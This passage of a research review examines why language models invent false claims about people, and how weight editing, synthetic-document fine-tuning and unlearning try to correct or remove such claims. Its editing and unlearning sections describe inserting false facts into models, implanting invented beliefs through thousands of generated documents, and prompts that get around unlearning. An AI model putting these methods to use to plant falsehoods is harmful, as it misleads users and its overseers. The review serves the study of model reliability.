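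*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) also found a model that usually answers when it lacks a fact. The paper tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model got 402 wrong and declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It never declined a question about an obscure older fact, though it got about two-thirds of those questions wrong. For instance, it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner at the 1968 Oscars. The model seems to have declined questions because they contained recent dates rather than because it lacked the answers.

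Kazei could make Qwen begin nearly any wrong answer with the opening words of a refusal by shifting its internal state along one direction, but only about a third of these replies became real refusals. Forcing the model to start with those words produced real refusals just as often. Shifting the state the opposite way turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers intact. So in this model, the direction controls how a reply begins and has little to do with the facts behind it.

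Language models therefore do not all refuse by default. Even Haiku guessed a sport for Batkin outside the chat format. How readily a chatbot declines probably depends on how much its developers trained it to decline.

Even that training may not prevent errors like the one about Karpathy. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of false answer by blocking attention to the name. If this changed the model's prediction a lot, the error relied on something the model associated with the name, as in the false answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. If the prediction changed little, the error depended little on the name. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 errors of the first kind and 7,381 of the second.

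When the model made an error based on an association, its internal states were much like those behind correct answers. Standard detection methods distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, against 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that ignored the name. The researchers also trained the model to decline questions on which it made one kind of error, while still answering those it got right. It learned to decline 82 percent of the questions where it had ignored the name, but only 33 percent of those where it had relied on an association. Association errors made up 14 percent of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1 percent about the least popular. Recognition signals may therefore do more to prevent invented claims about obscure people than about famous ones.

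### Whom models hold facts about

Before asking whether a model represents someone as a distinct individual, we need to know whether it has learned anything about them. Li and Shi (2026) measured this in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* with a score called NameRank. They asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 people and things, giving the name and a short description, such as a job and employer. Another model judged the answers, counting one only if it included a specific, correct fact that was hard to guess and didn't follow from the description.

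NameRank = number of models that gave such a fact / 36

Li and Shi's recognition score measures whether a model holds facts about a person, not whether the name is familiar. A fluent biography of the wrong person scores zero. Scores for invented people were at most 0.02, so lucky guesses do not inflate the score much.

| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
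| Originators of named AI methods | 0.65 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Authors listed on the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

A system card is a document a developer publishes about a new model. A score of 0.09 means that, on average, about three of the 36 models could give a fact about a given system card author. The working researchers have at least 500 citations each, so they are far better documented than most people, but the typical model gave no specific facts about most of them.

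A person's name can appear in text that a model could have trained on without the model knowing who they are. Models whose training data ended after the GPT-5 system card came out did no better on its authors than older models, with scores of 0.04 and 0.05. A name in a long list of contributors gives a model little information about that person.

Models may also know someone's work without connecting it to them. The software tool Tianshou scored 0.78, but its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. A quarter of the answers about Weng mentioned Tianshou, but none of the answers about Tianshou mentioned Weng. Common names are another obstacle. In earlier work, Li found that researchers with common East Asian surnames were about half as likely to be recognised, as we'd expect if models have trouble telling apart people with similar names.

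Most models have no facts about people who score near zero, so the choice between the single-record and association views hardly arises for these people. A false claim about such a person must usually come from the prompt, from facts about someone else or from a guess. For people in the middle, such as the working researchers, whether the choice arises depends on the model, since the panel ranged from models with 4 billion parameters to the largest commercial ones. The choice matters most for people near the top, but a high score doesn't show which view is right. A model counts towards the score if it gets one fact correct, and it could do that with a single link from the name to that fact.

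### Asking a model whom it knows

Small models answer badly when asked what they know about someone, although asking would be the simplest way to find out. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the "known" feature made "yes" only slightly more likely, so the model's explicit reports seem to depend little on the recognition signal.

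Li and Shi showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which one they knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or neither. A ranking based on the three models' combined choices had a correlation of 0.83 with NameRank. But among the people and things a model knew, its ranking was almost unrelated to how well it had described them, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.04. The three models' rankings agreed closely with each other, at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that the models report how famous a name is in general, not what they themselves know.

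That conclusion is probably too strong. The near-zero correlations are hard to interpret because, as Li and Shi acknowledge, the scores for how well a model described different people are not on a common scale. Other results from the same test suggest that the models have some access to their own knowledge. When a model knew only one of the two names, it picked the right one 63 to 74 percent of the time and the wrong one 9 to 14 percent of the time. In a small set of these pairs, the name the model didn't know was the more famous one. Models that reported only fame should have picked that name, but these models did so at most 9 percent of the time and more often said that they knew neither.

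The models almost never claimed to know people or things that didn't exist. They preferred an invented name to one they knew in only one of 684 comparisons. So a leading model that says it doesn't know Orla Venn may be too cautious, but if it claimed to know her, that would be some evidence that it had learned something about her. The claim wouldn't show that the model could answer a particular question about her, just as Haiku's familiarity with Karpathy didn't mean it could name one of his papers.

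## How false biographical claims arise

If a model has no facts about a person and doesn't decline to answer, it has to draw the details from elsewhere. A confabulation is a fluent, specific and false claim that has no source. Confabulations have at least four causes, and a model can also repeat a falsehood from a source. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Orla Venn, the court reporter.

| Cause | Where the false detail comes from | Possible false claim about Venn |
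|---|---|---|
| Guessing | People with similar names or jobs | She was born in Dublin |
| Merging namesakes | Another person called Orla Venn | She is a qualified accountant |
| Drifting to a strong association | Something that the training text often mentions near her name | A jury convicted her of fraud |
| Swapping roles | Another person in a text the model has just read | A jury convicted her of fraud |
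| Repeating a false source | An article or web page that is wrong | A jury convicted her of fraud |

Three of the causes can produce the same sentence, so each cause needs its own test.

### Guessing from a name or a type

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports how BERT, an early language model, answered questions about the native languages of French-speaking actors. It gave French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. The last two answers are wrong and follow the sound of the names. BERT could have reached the correct answer for Marais the same way.

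To measure how much such guesses helped, the researchers removed questions whose answers could be guessed from the name. They asked BERT which languages each part of a person's name was common in, and dropped the question about that person if the right answer was in the top three. This removed 58 percent of the questions about native languages. They also dropped questions whose answer is part of the name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. BERT's accuracy on the whole test fell from 29.2 to 20.2 percent, mostly because of removing this second group. When BERT received a vector for the particular person or thing instead of the name, its accuracy fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent.

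Researchers now deliberately use language models' ability to infer traits from names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) infers people's ethnicity from their names without training a model for the task, and says this should work best for names distinctive to one group. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) predicts nationality by having a model recall famous people with the same or similar names. But *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) notes that migration and international marriages make names less reliable indicators of nationality. A guess based on a name can be wrong about the person the user asked about even if it is right for most people with that name.

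If a name offers no clue, a model can answer from the rest of the question. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, a model might say that an unknown person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. In Llama 3 8B, errors that depended little on the name made up 94 percent of all answers about the least popular subjects and 34 percent about the most popular. The model's states just before these errors were also fairly similar across subjects. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was about 0.5 in a late layer, compared with 0.2 for correct answers.

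Researchers can identify a guess by changing the name in the question. If the model also places Linda Robertson in Portland, it is probably guessing from the type of question. If it changes Venn's birthplace from Dublin to Naples when given an Italian-sounding name, it is guessing from the name. Blocking attention to the name, as Cheang and colleagues did, can't distinguish a guess from the name from a real association with the person, because both depend on the name.

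### Inventing the names themselves

Models also guess when asked for people's names. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. The prompt gave the models no way to decline.

The team measured error as 1 minus the Jaccard index of the model's author list and the true one. If a paper has two authors and the model names one of them and two other people, only one of the four names is on both lists, so the error is 0.75. For papers with at most two citations, the average error was above 0.98 for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude.

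The wrong names resembled those in the research community. Chinese names made up 16.2 percent of the real author entries and 17.3 percent of the wrong ones. The scoring checks only whether a name belongs on the paper, so some of the wrong names may belong to real researchers in the same field. In those cases the model may have named an associated person instead of making one up.

A model that gives a wrong author list may still have stored some information about who wrote the paper. GPT-4o could often pick the true list from four options, even for the least cited papers, where it scored 79 percent after a correction for lucky guesses. The score fell to 53 percent when each wrong option replaced one author with a real collaborator of the first author. Even this lower score may overstate what the model had stored, because if each wrong option changes a different author, the model could find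 the true list by choosing the one that most resembles the other three.

Zhong and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between correct and invented names in two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2. A probe on the internal state at the end of each name separated the two kinds with an AUROC of about 0.81 in both models. About 97 percent of the names were invented, so even a random ranking would score about 0.97 out of 1 on average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts invented names first. The probe scored only about 2 percent higher, but it had little room to improve on the random ranking.

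The probe would be more useful if it could find the few correct names, but their rarity makes that hard. A simpler classifier in the same study had a balanced accuracy of 76 percent. If 27 of 1,000 names were correct, a detector with that accuracy on both correct and invented names would accept about 21 correct names and 234 invented ones, so 92 percent of the names it accepted would be wrong.

The models' internal states before they wrote any name also carried information about the paper's citation count. On 50 papers whose authors Qwen normally got right, the team pushed its states away from those typical of correct answers. This raised the error rate from 10 to 70 percent, compared with at most 48 percent for random pushes of the same size. Pushing toward the states typical of correct answers didn't help the model name authors it had missed.

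### Merging namesakes

A model can write a false biography by combining details that are each true of different people with the same name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that several people share, gave models five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name, and asked for a biography. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but it was another Dick Hanley, from American football, who died in 1970.

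FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, splits a text into single facts and counts the share that Wikipedia supports. It gives the Hanley biography 100 percent. Chiang and Lee proposed a stricter measure, which groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the real person who best fits them, and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. A paragraph that combined three men called John Hemming scored 100 percent on FActScore and 71 percent on the stricter measure. For the Llama 2 and Tulu models that human annotators checked, the stricter scores were 8 to 16 percent lower. These models date from 2023, when ChatGPT already did much better.

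Namesakes also cause trouble when a model has no passages to read. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built a database of 1.6 million people, places and other things by repeatedly asking GPT-5.1 for facts. A request for facts about "Munich" could mean the German city or a film by Steven Spielberg, so they gave every entry a short description and included it in the request. When a new fact contained a name already in the database, GPT-5-mini used the context and the descriptions to decide whether the name referred to an existing entry. Of 100 sampled matches to an existing entry with the same name, 98 were correct.

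The paper also asserts that language models have no representation of entities, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The word "Munich" on its own would be ambiguous even to a model with a perfect record of both the city and the film. The 98 percent result is not conclusive either, because a city and a film are much easier to tell apart than two reporters.

To test whether the model has merged two people, investigators can look for someone with the same name who fits the false detail, then repeat the question with information that rules that person out. If the accounting qualification disappears when the user adds that Venn has never worked in finance, the model probably took it from the accountant.

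### Drifting to a strong association

A model can make a false claim based on a real association. For example, it might correctly link Barack Obama with Chicago but wrongly give the city as his birthplace. There are many opportunities for such errors when two people are similar, because most of what is true of one is also true of the other.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. One question asks the model to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, given a description of a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten, because Einstein fits every part of the description except the last.

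The team tested four model families, each with two reasoning settings. Error rates ranged from 2.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. The team had used Gemini to help write the questions, which may have favoured it. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no error rate was above 3.4 percent, and six of the eight setups made no errors. Most of the difficulty was therefore in recalling and using the facts, rather than in comparing two descriptions.

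The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately, for example whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. The table gives error rates for three of the setups.

| Setup | All questions | Both separate answers correct | Wrong scientist more famous | Wrong scientist not more famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 17.4% | 34.2% |
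| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 13.5% |

Claude made many of its errors even though it could state the deciding fact. In 61 percent of the cases it got wrong, it had answered both separate yes-or-no questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky, but luck is unlikely to explain so many. So a false claim about someone doesn't show that the model lacks the true fact or has stored a false one.

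The last two columns are a problem for the paper's own theory, which blames the errors on how often things appear in training text. Leaving out a factor for how confidently the model answers, the theory says

odds of the wrong answer ≈ (F_wrong / F_right) × (s_wrong / s_right)

F is how often each scientist appears in the training text, and s is the share of those appearances that involve the association. In all eight setups, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, even though a more famous wrong scientist should lead to more errors, other things being equal.

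The team replies that the pull comes from particular associations, such as a prize or a university, rather than from fame in general. The formula allows this. If the wrong scientist appears three times as often but the share is one-sixth as large, the odds are 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, which favours the right answer. But the team couldn't measure either frequency in the training text, so almost any result could fit the formula. A simpler explanation is that models know more about famous scientists and can rule them out more easily. In line with this, when models answered only one of the two separate questions correctly, they made more errors if they had missed the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than if they had missed the fact about the right one.

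The case of Brian Hood looks like an error of this kind. Hood, an Australian mayor, was a whistleblower who had helped expose a bribery scandal involving a subsidiary of the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (Reuters, 2023) reports that members of the public told him ChatGPT had falsely described him as one of the guilty parties. *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) notes that he had won praise for his courage.

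ChatGPT linked Hood to the right scandal but gave him the wrong role. This error would occur if the model had stored a strong link between his name and the bribery but little about what he did. That explanation is inferred from the output, because outsiders can't examine the model's activations, and a stored false fact would look the same to a user. Wilding (2024) reports that a later version, ChatGPT 4.0, no longer made the claim, but this doesn't show what had caused it.

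Investigators can test for drift by asking for the true fact in a different form. If the old model had answered "Brian Hood" when asked who reported the bribery, it would have encoded his role but failed to use it. Investigators can also ask several unrelated questions about the person. If the model brings up the scandal in every answer, it probably strongly associates the person with it.

### Swapping roles within a text

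A model can also read an accurate text and attribute an event to the wrong person, for example if the binding tags of two people are too similar. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a model's identification of speakers in meeting transcripts with that of human research assistants. The two gave completely different names in 125 cases. In 86 percent of those cases, the name the model gave appeared elsewhere in the transcript, so the model had apparently attached a real name to the wrong passage rather than invented a speaker.

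Names can also influence these errors. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* cites earlier research in which associations with people's names led models to write false summaries. An error in a summary of an accurate article can therefore be a guess rather than a swap.

Martin Bernklau's case could be either a swap or an association. Bernklau is a German journalist who spent years reporting on criminal trials. Microsoft's Copilot falsely presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. The AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau* dates the incident to 16 August 2024. heise online reports that the claims disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned a few days later.

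Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, argues in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that Copilot had learned to associate Bernklau's name with the words in his court reports. Bernklau also suspects that his court reporting caused the false accusations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. Both explanations are inferences, since neither man could examine the model.

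Copilot can also search the web. When The Decoder's writer later asked it about Bernklau, it answered from a news report about the false accusations. If it retrieved his court reports in August, it could have mistaken him for the defendant while processing them. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, so his byline may have been the only full name in an article about a crime.

Asking Copilot again with web search turned off would help separate the two explanations. If the accusation disappeared, investigators could put one of the articles back into the prompt with an invented name in the byline. If the model then accused the invented reporter, it would be swapping roles, because it could have no association with that name.

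### Repeating a false source

Language models are trained on false sentences the same way as true ones, and a chatbot that searches the web can copy a false statement word for word. In both cases the model may represent the person correctly and use the source accurately.

Careful publications also contain biographical errors. The paper by Cheang and colleagues gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a correct answer. Obama taught law in Chicago, but he went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. A model that learned the claim from that paper would be making a false statement by reproducing its source accurately.

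To confirm this cause, investigators have to find the source and show that the model could have used it. If a chatbot has web search, they can remove the source page and ask again. If a model's training data is public, they can search it. Zhong and colleagues did something similar with Infini-gram, a tool that counts phrases in collections of trillions of tokens, including the training text of the open model OLMo 2. If a developer keeps its training text private, nobody outside the company can search it.

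A chatbot's citation isn't enough to show that a false claim came from a source. The cited page has to exist, and it has to make the claim itself. Sands describes how ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. News reports about Bernklau are real and now contain both his name and the accusations, but they say the accusations are false. If a chatbot drew on one of those reports and left that out, the error would be the chatbot's, not the newspaper's.

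## Correcting a claim by changing the model's weights

Suppose a model completes "Orla Venn's role in the Roake fraud trial was that of" with "defendant", even with no article in the prompt. Its weights seem to hold a false claim, and its developers want the answer to be "reporter". Retraining the whole model would be expensive. Model editing instead changes a small part of the weights to change the model's answer about one fact. A good edit must also work when the question is reworded and leave other answers unchanged.

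### The rank-one update

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. It changes a single matrix, W, in one MLP block. At the last subject token, here "enn", the block's neurons produce a list of activations, which ROME treats as a key k. The matrix turns the key into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, which ROME treats as the value:

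value = Wk

ROME computes Venn's key, k\*, by putting each of 50 short random texts in front of her name and averaging the activations at "enn". It finds the new value, v\*, by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "reporter" when that vector replaces the block's output at the same token. The search also penalises vectors that change how the model continues "Orla Venn is a", which helps preserve the rest of what the model associates with her.

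ROME then needs a new matrix Ŵ that turns k\* into v\* and disturbs everything else as little as possible. If the columns of K are the other keys and the columns of V their values, the problem is to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

ROME assumes that the old matrix already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix can, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Write C for KKᵀ. At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error must be balanced by the constraint, so for some vector λ

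ŴC = VKᵀ + λk\*ᵀ = WC + λk\*ᵀ

Multiplying by the inverse of C gives

Ŵ = W + λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

and the condition Ŵk\* = v\* fixes λ:

λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change to W is a rank-one matrix, one column multiplied by one row. A sample of Wikipedia text is enough to estimate C, without listing every key in the model.

The same algebra shows what happens to everyone else. For another key k, the block's output moves by s × (v\* − Wk\*), where

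s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

So s is the share of Venn's edit that the other key receives. Suppose keys have only two numbers, C is the identity matrix and Venn's key is (3, 1). If Roake's key is (−1, 3), his share is 0 and the edit doesn't affect him. If another woman's key is (2, 1), she receives 7/10 of the edit.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the original one in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more likely than the false one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored 100 percent on the edited prompts, but only 40.4 percent on the similar subjects.

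### What the edit treats as a person

ROME's key depends on the name and not on the question. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) points out that two facts about one subject therefore share a key, and that a matrix can give only one output per key. ROME thus assumes that the edited layer retrieves whatever it retrieves about Venn through one vector. This resembles the single-record view, except that the record belongs to a name rather than to a person.

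Nothing in the 50 random texts distinguishes Orla Venn the reporter from Orla Venn the accountant, so ROME would compute the same key for both. An edit meant for the reporter also applies to the accountant, unless the text around the accountant's name moves her key far enough from the one ROME computed.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured a normalised version of s in Llama 2 and found that 512 tokens of unrelated text could reduce it from 1 to a value between 0.2 and 0.9. An edit could therefore affect some mentions of the accountant and miss some mentions of the reporter.

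Nobody appears to have measured whether editing a claim about one person changes a model's answers about a namesake. The nearest evidence concerns people and things with different names. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, keys for the same subject in differently worded prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92, while keys for distinct subjects were nearly perpendicular, at 0.04 in one example. It concludes that an edit to one subject should barely affect others. But Yan and colleagues found that the keys for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant overlap once C⁻¹ has reweighted them, so an edit to one may partly affect the other despite their different names.

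A simple, direct test would be to change the university that a model gives for Michael Jordan the basketball player, then ask where Michael Jordan the computer scientist studied, with enough context to identify him.

### Editing a layer that doesn't hold the fact

Meng and colleagues used average causal tracing results to choose which layers to edit. If an edit works by rewriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then edited each one at several layers.

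The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger traces (correlation −0.13). Except at the last layer, edits achieved on average more than 96 percent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

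Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. Yan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the algebra of an edit, which adds a new value that outweighs the old ones without deleting them. A successful edit to Venn's role therefore wouldn't show that the edited layer had held the false conviction, or that the edit had removed it.

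### Related facts that don't follow

If a jury didn't convict Venn, she didn't go to prison for the fraud either. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact also changes a model's answers about the facts that follow from it. After an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, for instance, the model should also identify Lily-Rose Depp as Jack's sister. The researchers counted only successful edits and tested only facts the model had got right before the edit.

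Models mostly failed to update the logical consequences of an edited fact. In GPT-J, ROME got 53.8 percent of these consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 percent for popular ones, about whom the model has more to revise. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences as the hardest kind to get right.

Facts that should have stayed the same often changed. After ROME edits to GPT-2, the model correctly answered only 37.6 percent of questions about other facts on the same subject that the edit should not have affected. This is a serious problem for a biography, since correcting Venn's role in the trial could make the model get her employer or birthplace wrong. We would expect this if several facts depend on one vector and the edit replaces that vector to change one of them.

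Edits carried over much better to a subject's aliases, such as from Prince to Prince Roger Nelson. They did so at least 86.8 percent of the time, as the single-record view predicts. But Yan and colleagues give an example in which an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica fails for "Republic of Slovenia", and rephrasing a subject generally reduced the similarity of its keys from 1 to below 0.4. The success rate for aliases and the similarity of keys aren't directly comparable, since the success rate is based on the model's answers, and many aliases share words with the original name.

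Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing a model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's landmark. A model edited to describe Venn as a reporter might still give her name when asked whom the jury convicted.

Even a successful edit can lead a model to make up other false details that fit the change. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine.

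### More realistic tests

Most early tests of editing were too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers from Llama 2 7B, then tested the edited models under conditions like those of ordinary use. The average success rate was 38.5 percent, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. ROME's success rate was 58.5 percent.

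Two testing practices had inflated the earlier scores. One is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "court reporter" and the model starts with "tax", the test still supplies "court" and gives credit if the model then predicts "reporter". The other is cutting off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides anything the model would have written next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating his name. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B stop by itself, ROME's score fell from 95.4 to 47.8 percent on bare questions.

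A company that receives many complaints would also have to make many edits to one model. After 1,000 sequential edits, ROME's success rate was at most 0.1 percent in each of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) attributes such failures to overlap between the representations of different facts, which makes each edit interfere with the model's original knowledge and with earlier edits.

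Researchers have found damage from editing that the usual tests miss. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) reports that leading methods often score above 90 on standard tests but fall below 90, and sometimes below 60, on a broader one. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its remembered answer to one in a retrieved passage. After 1,000 edits with a carefully tuned form of fine-tuning, the model's score on a general knowledge exam was unchanged to four decimal places. But on unedited facts, the strength of that preference varied 36 percent less from case to case, so the model distinguished less between reliable and unreliable passages. Correcting a thousand biographies might therefore make a chatbot worse at using articles about other people.

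### Successors to ROME

MEMIT, by the same group, spreads each change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. *MEMIT-Merge* handles several facts about one subject by finding a single value that satisfies them all. Correcting a false claim that Venn was convicted would need this, because such a claim usually comes with false details about the sentence and the victim.

Liu and colleagues found that such joint edits are fragile. With a single edited fact, the model still gave the new answer after random changes to the value of up to about 93 units, but the limit fell to about 23 when several facts about one subject were edited. Rewording the prompt moved the output by about 26 units, enough to lose the new answers. The matrix C caused part of this movement, because its inverse magnifies small differences between keys. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the movement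 to about 17 units.

Other methods aim for long sequences of edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) limits how far the weights can drift and remains stable through 10,000 edits on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a separate memory to one MLP layer, which retrieves a correction when the current key is close enough to a stored one. Its score stays above 0.93 out of 1 after 50,000 edits, while earlier methods fail before 10,000. However, this test used ZsRE, a set of short factual questions. Yang and colleagues found that the average score on ZsRE dropped from 95.6 to 43.8 percent under realistic conditions.

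If methods are judged instead by how thoroughly a model adopts a new fact, the strongest is a kind of fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated an invented claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. They compared this method with AlphaEdit, a leading method derived from ROME, on 24 false claims.

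The model trained on documents used most of the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, after learning that cakes bake at 450°F, it would apply that temperature when writing code for an oven. It usually kept to a claim even when told that its training had included something false, though claims that contradicted basic science were weaker. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) likewise found that presenting new facts through stories helped in every setting tested.

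These results fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that training on varied biographies attaches facts to a name, while training on repeated copies of one biography mostly doesn't. For Venn, developers would train the model on thousands of different texts in which she reports on the trial. This could also make the model mention the trial when it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the new claim in answer to unrelated questions when they were trained without the ordinary web text and a marker at the start of each document. A chatbot that mentions a fraud trial whenever someone asks about Venn would be little improvement, even if it gets her role right.

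### Steering at one person's neuron

Engineers could also leave the weights alone and change the model's activity whenever a name appears. In an appendix to their work on entity cells, Yona and colleagues try this on the question of whom Barack Obama married. They add a vector δ to the residual stream at his name, in the layer that contains his cell, and adjust δ to minimise

a × (loss on the new spouse) + b × (loss on other facts) + c × ‖δ‖

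The first term covers four ways of asking about his wife. The second covers six facts to preserve, such as his birthplace and his party. The weights a, b and c balance the terms, and the last term keeps the vector small.

This demonstration covers one person and one fact, and the researchers tested the vector on the same ten prompts they used to find it. All six preserved facts are about Obama, so the test can't show whether answers about Michelle Obama or anyone else changed. The vector can also alter every dimension of the residual stream, so its success isn't evidence that Obama's cell stores his marriage. The same vector would apply to any other Barack Obama whose name triggered it, and somebody as obscure as Venn probably has no cell to identify the right layer.

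### Removing everything about a person

Venn might prefer the model to hold nothing about her at all. Methods for this, known as machine unlearning, typically train a model to do worse on text about the target and as well as before on other text. In its simplest form, the training minimises

loss on text to keep − loss on text to forget

TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, tests unlearning on 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can train a second model without the forgotten ones and check whether the two models behave alike. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried matched the second model closely enough to count as effective.

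RWKU, by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues, uses 200 real public figures as unlearning targets and gives the unlearning method only each person's name, as a real request might. It tests the model with 13,131 questions about the targets, including prompts designed to get around the unlearning, and 11,379 about closely related subjects, which the model should still answer correctly. After unlearning, models produced more information about the targets on fill-in-the-blank sentences and the prompts designed to get around the unlearning than on direct questions, so a model that no longer answers "Who is she?" may still complete a sentence about her.

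Knowledge that seems removed can also come back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) trained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on the rest. These couldn't be guessed from the facts used in training, yet the models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on facts learned during pretraining, so the weights must still have held most of that information. Shone and Dunlap's results on hazardous knowledge also suggested that most methods hide information rather than remove it. Deeb and Roger add that tests on facts learned in a short extra round of training, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

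Finding where a model stores a fact seems to help little with erasing it. Hase and colleagues also tried to make true answers less probable, such as Spain for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. Across this and their other editing variants, tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation in editing success.

Unlearning could make false claims more likely. If it removes the facts about a public figure but leaves the recognition signal for the name, the model may still answer without the facts it needs to be correct. Something similar happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a paper he didn't write.

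### When there is no fact to change

Cohen and colleagues distinguish changing a fact that a model already holds from injecting one that it lacks. If "the jury convicted Orla Venn" is a confabulation based on her name and the words "fraud trial", the weights contain no false fact about her to change, so the correction has to be injected. Injection can work for a single question, since all the corrections in Yang and colleagues' test were to questions the model had got wrong. But a model that has learned that Venn was a reporter can still invent her birthplace, her employer or a different trial. Each invention would need its own edit, and other little-known reporters would need their own sets of edits.

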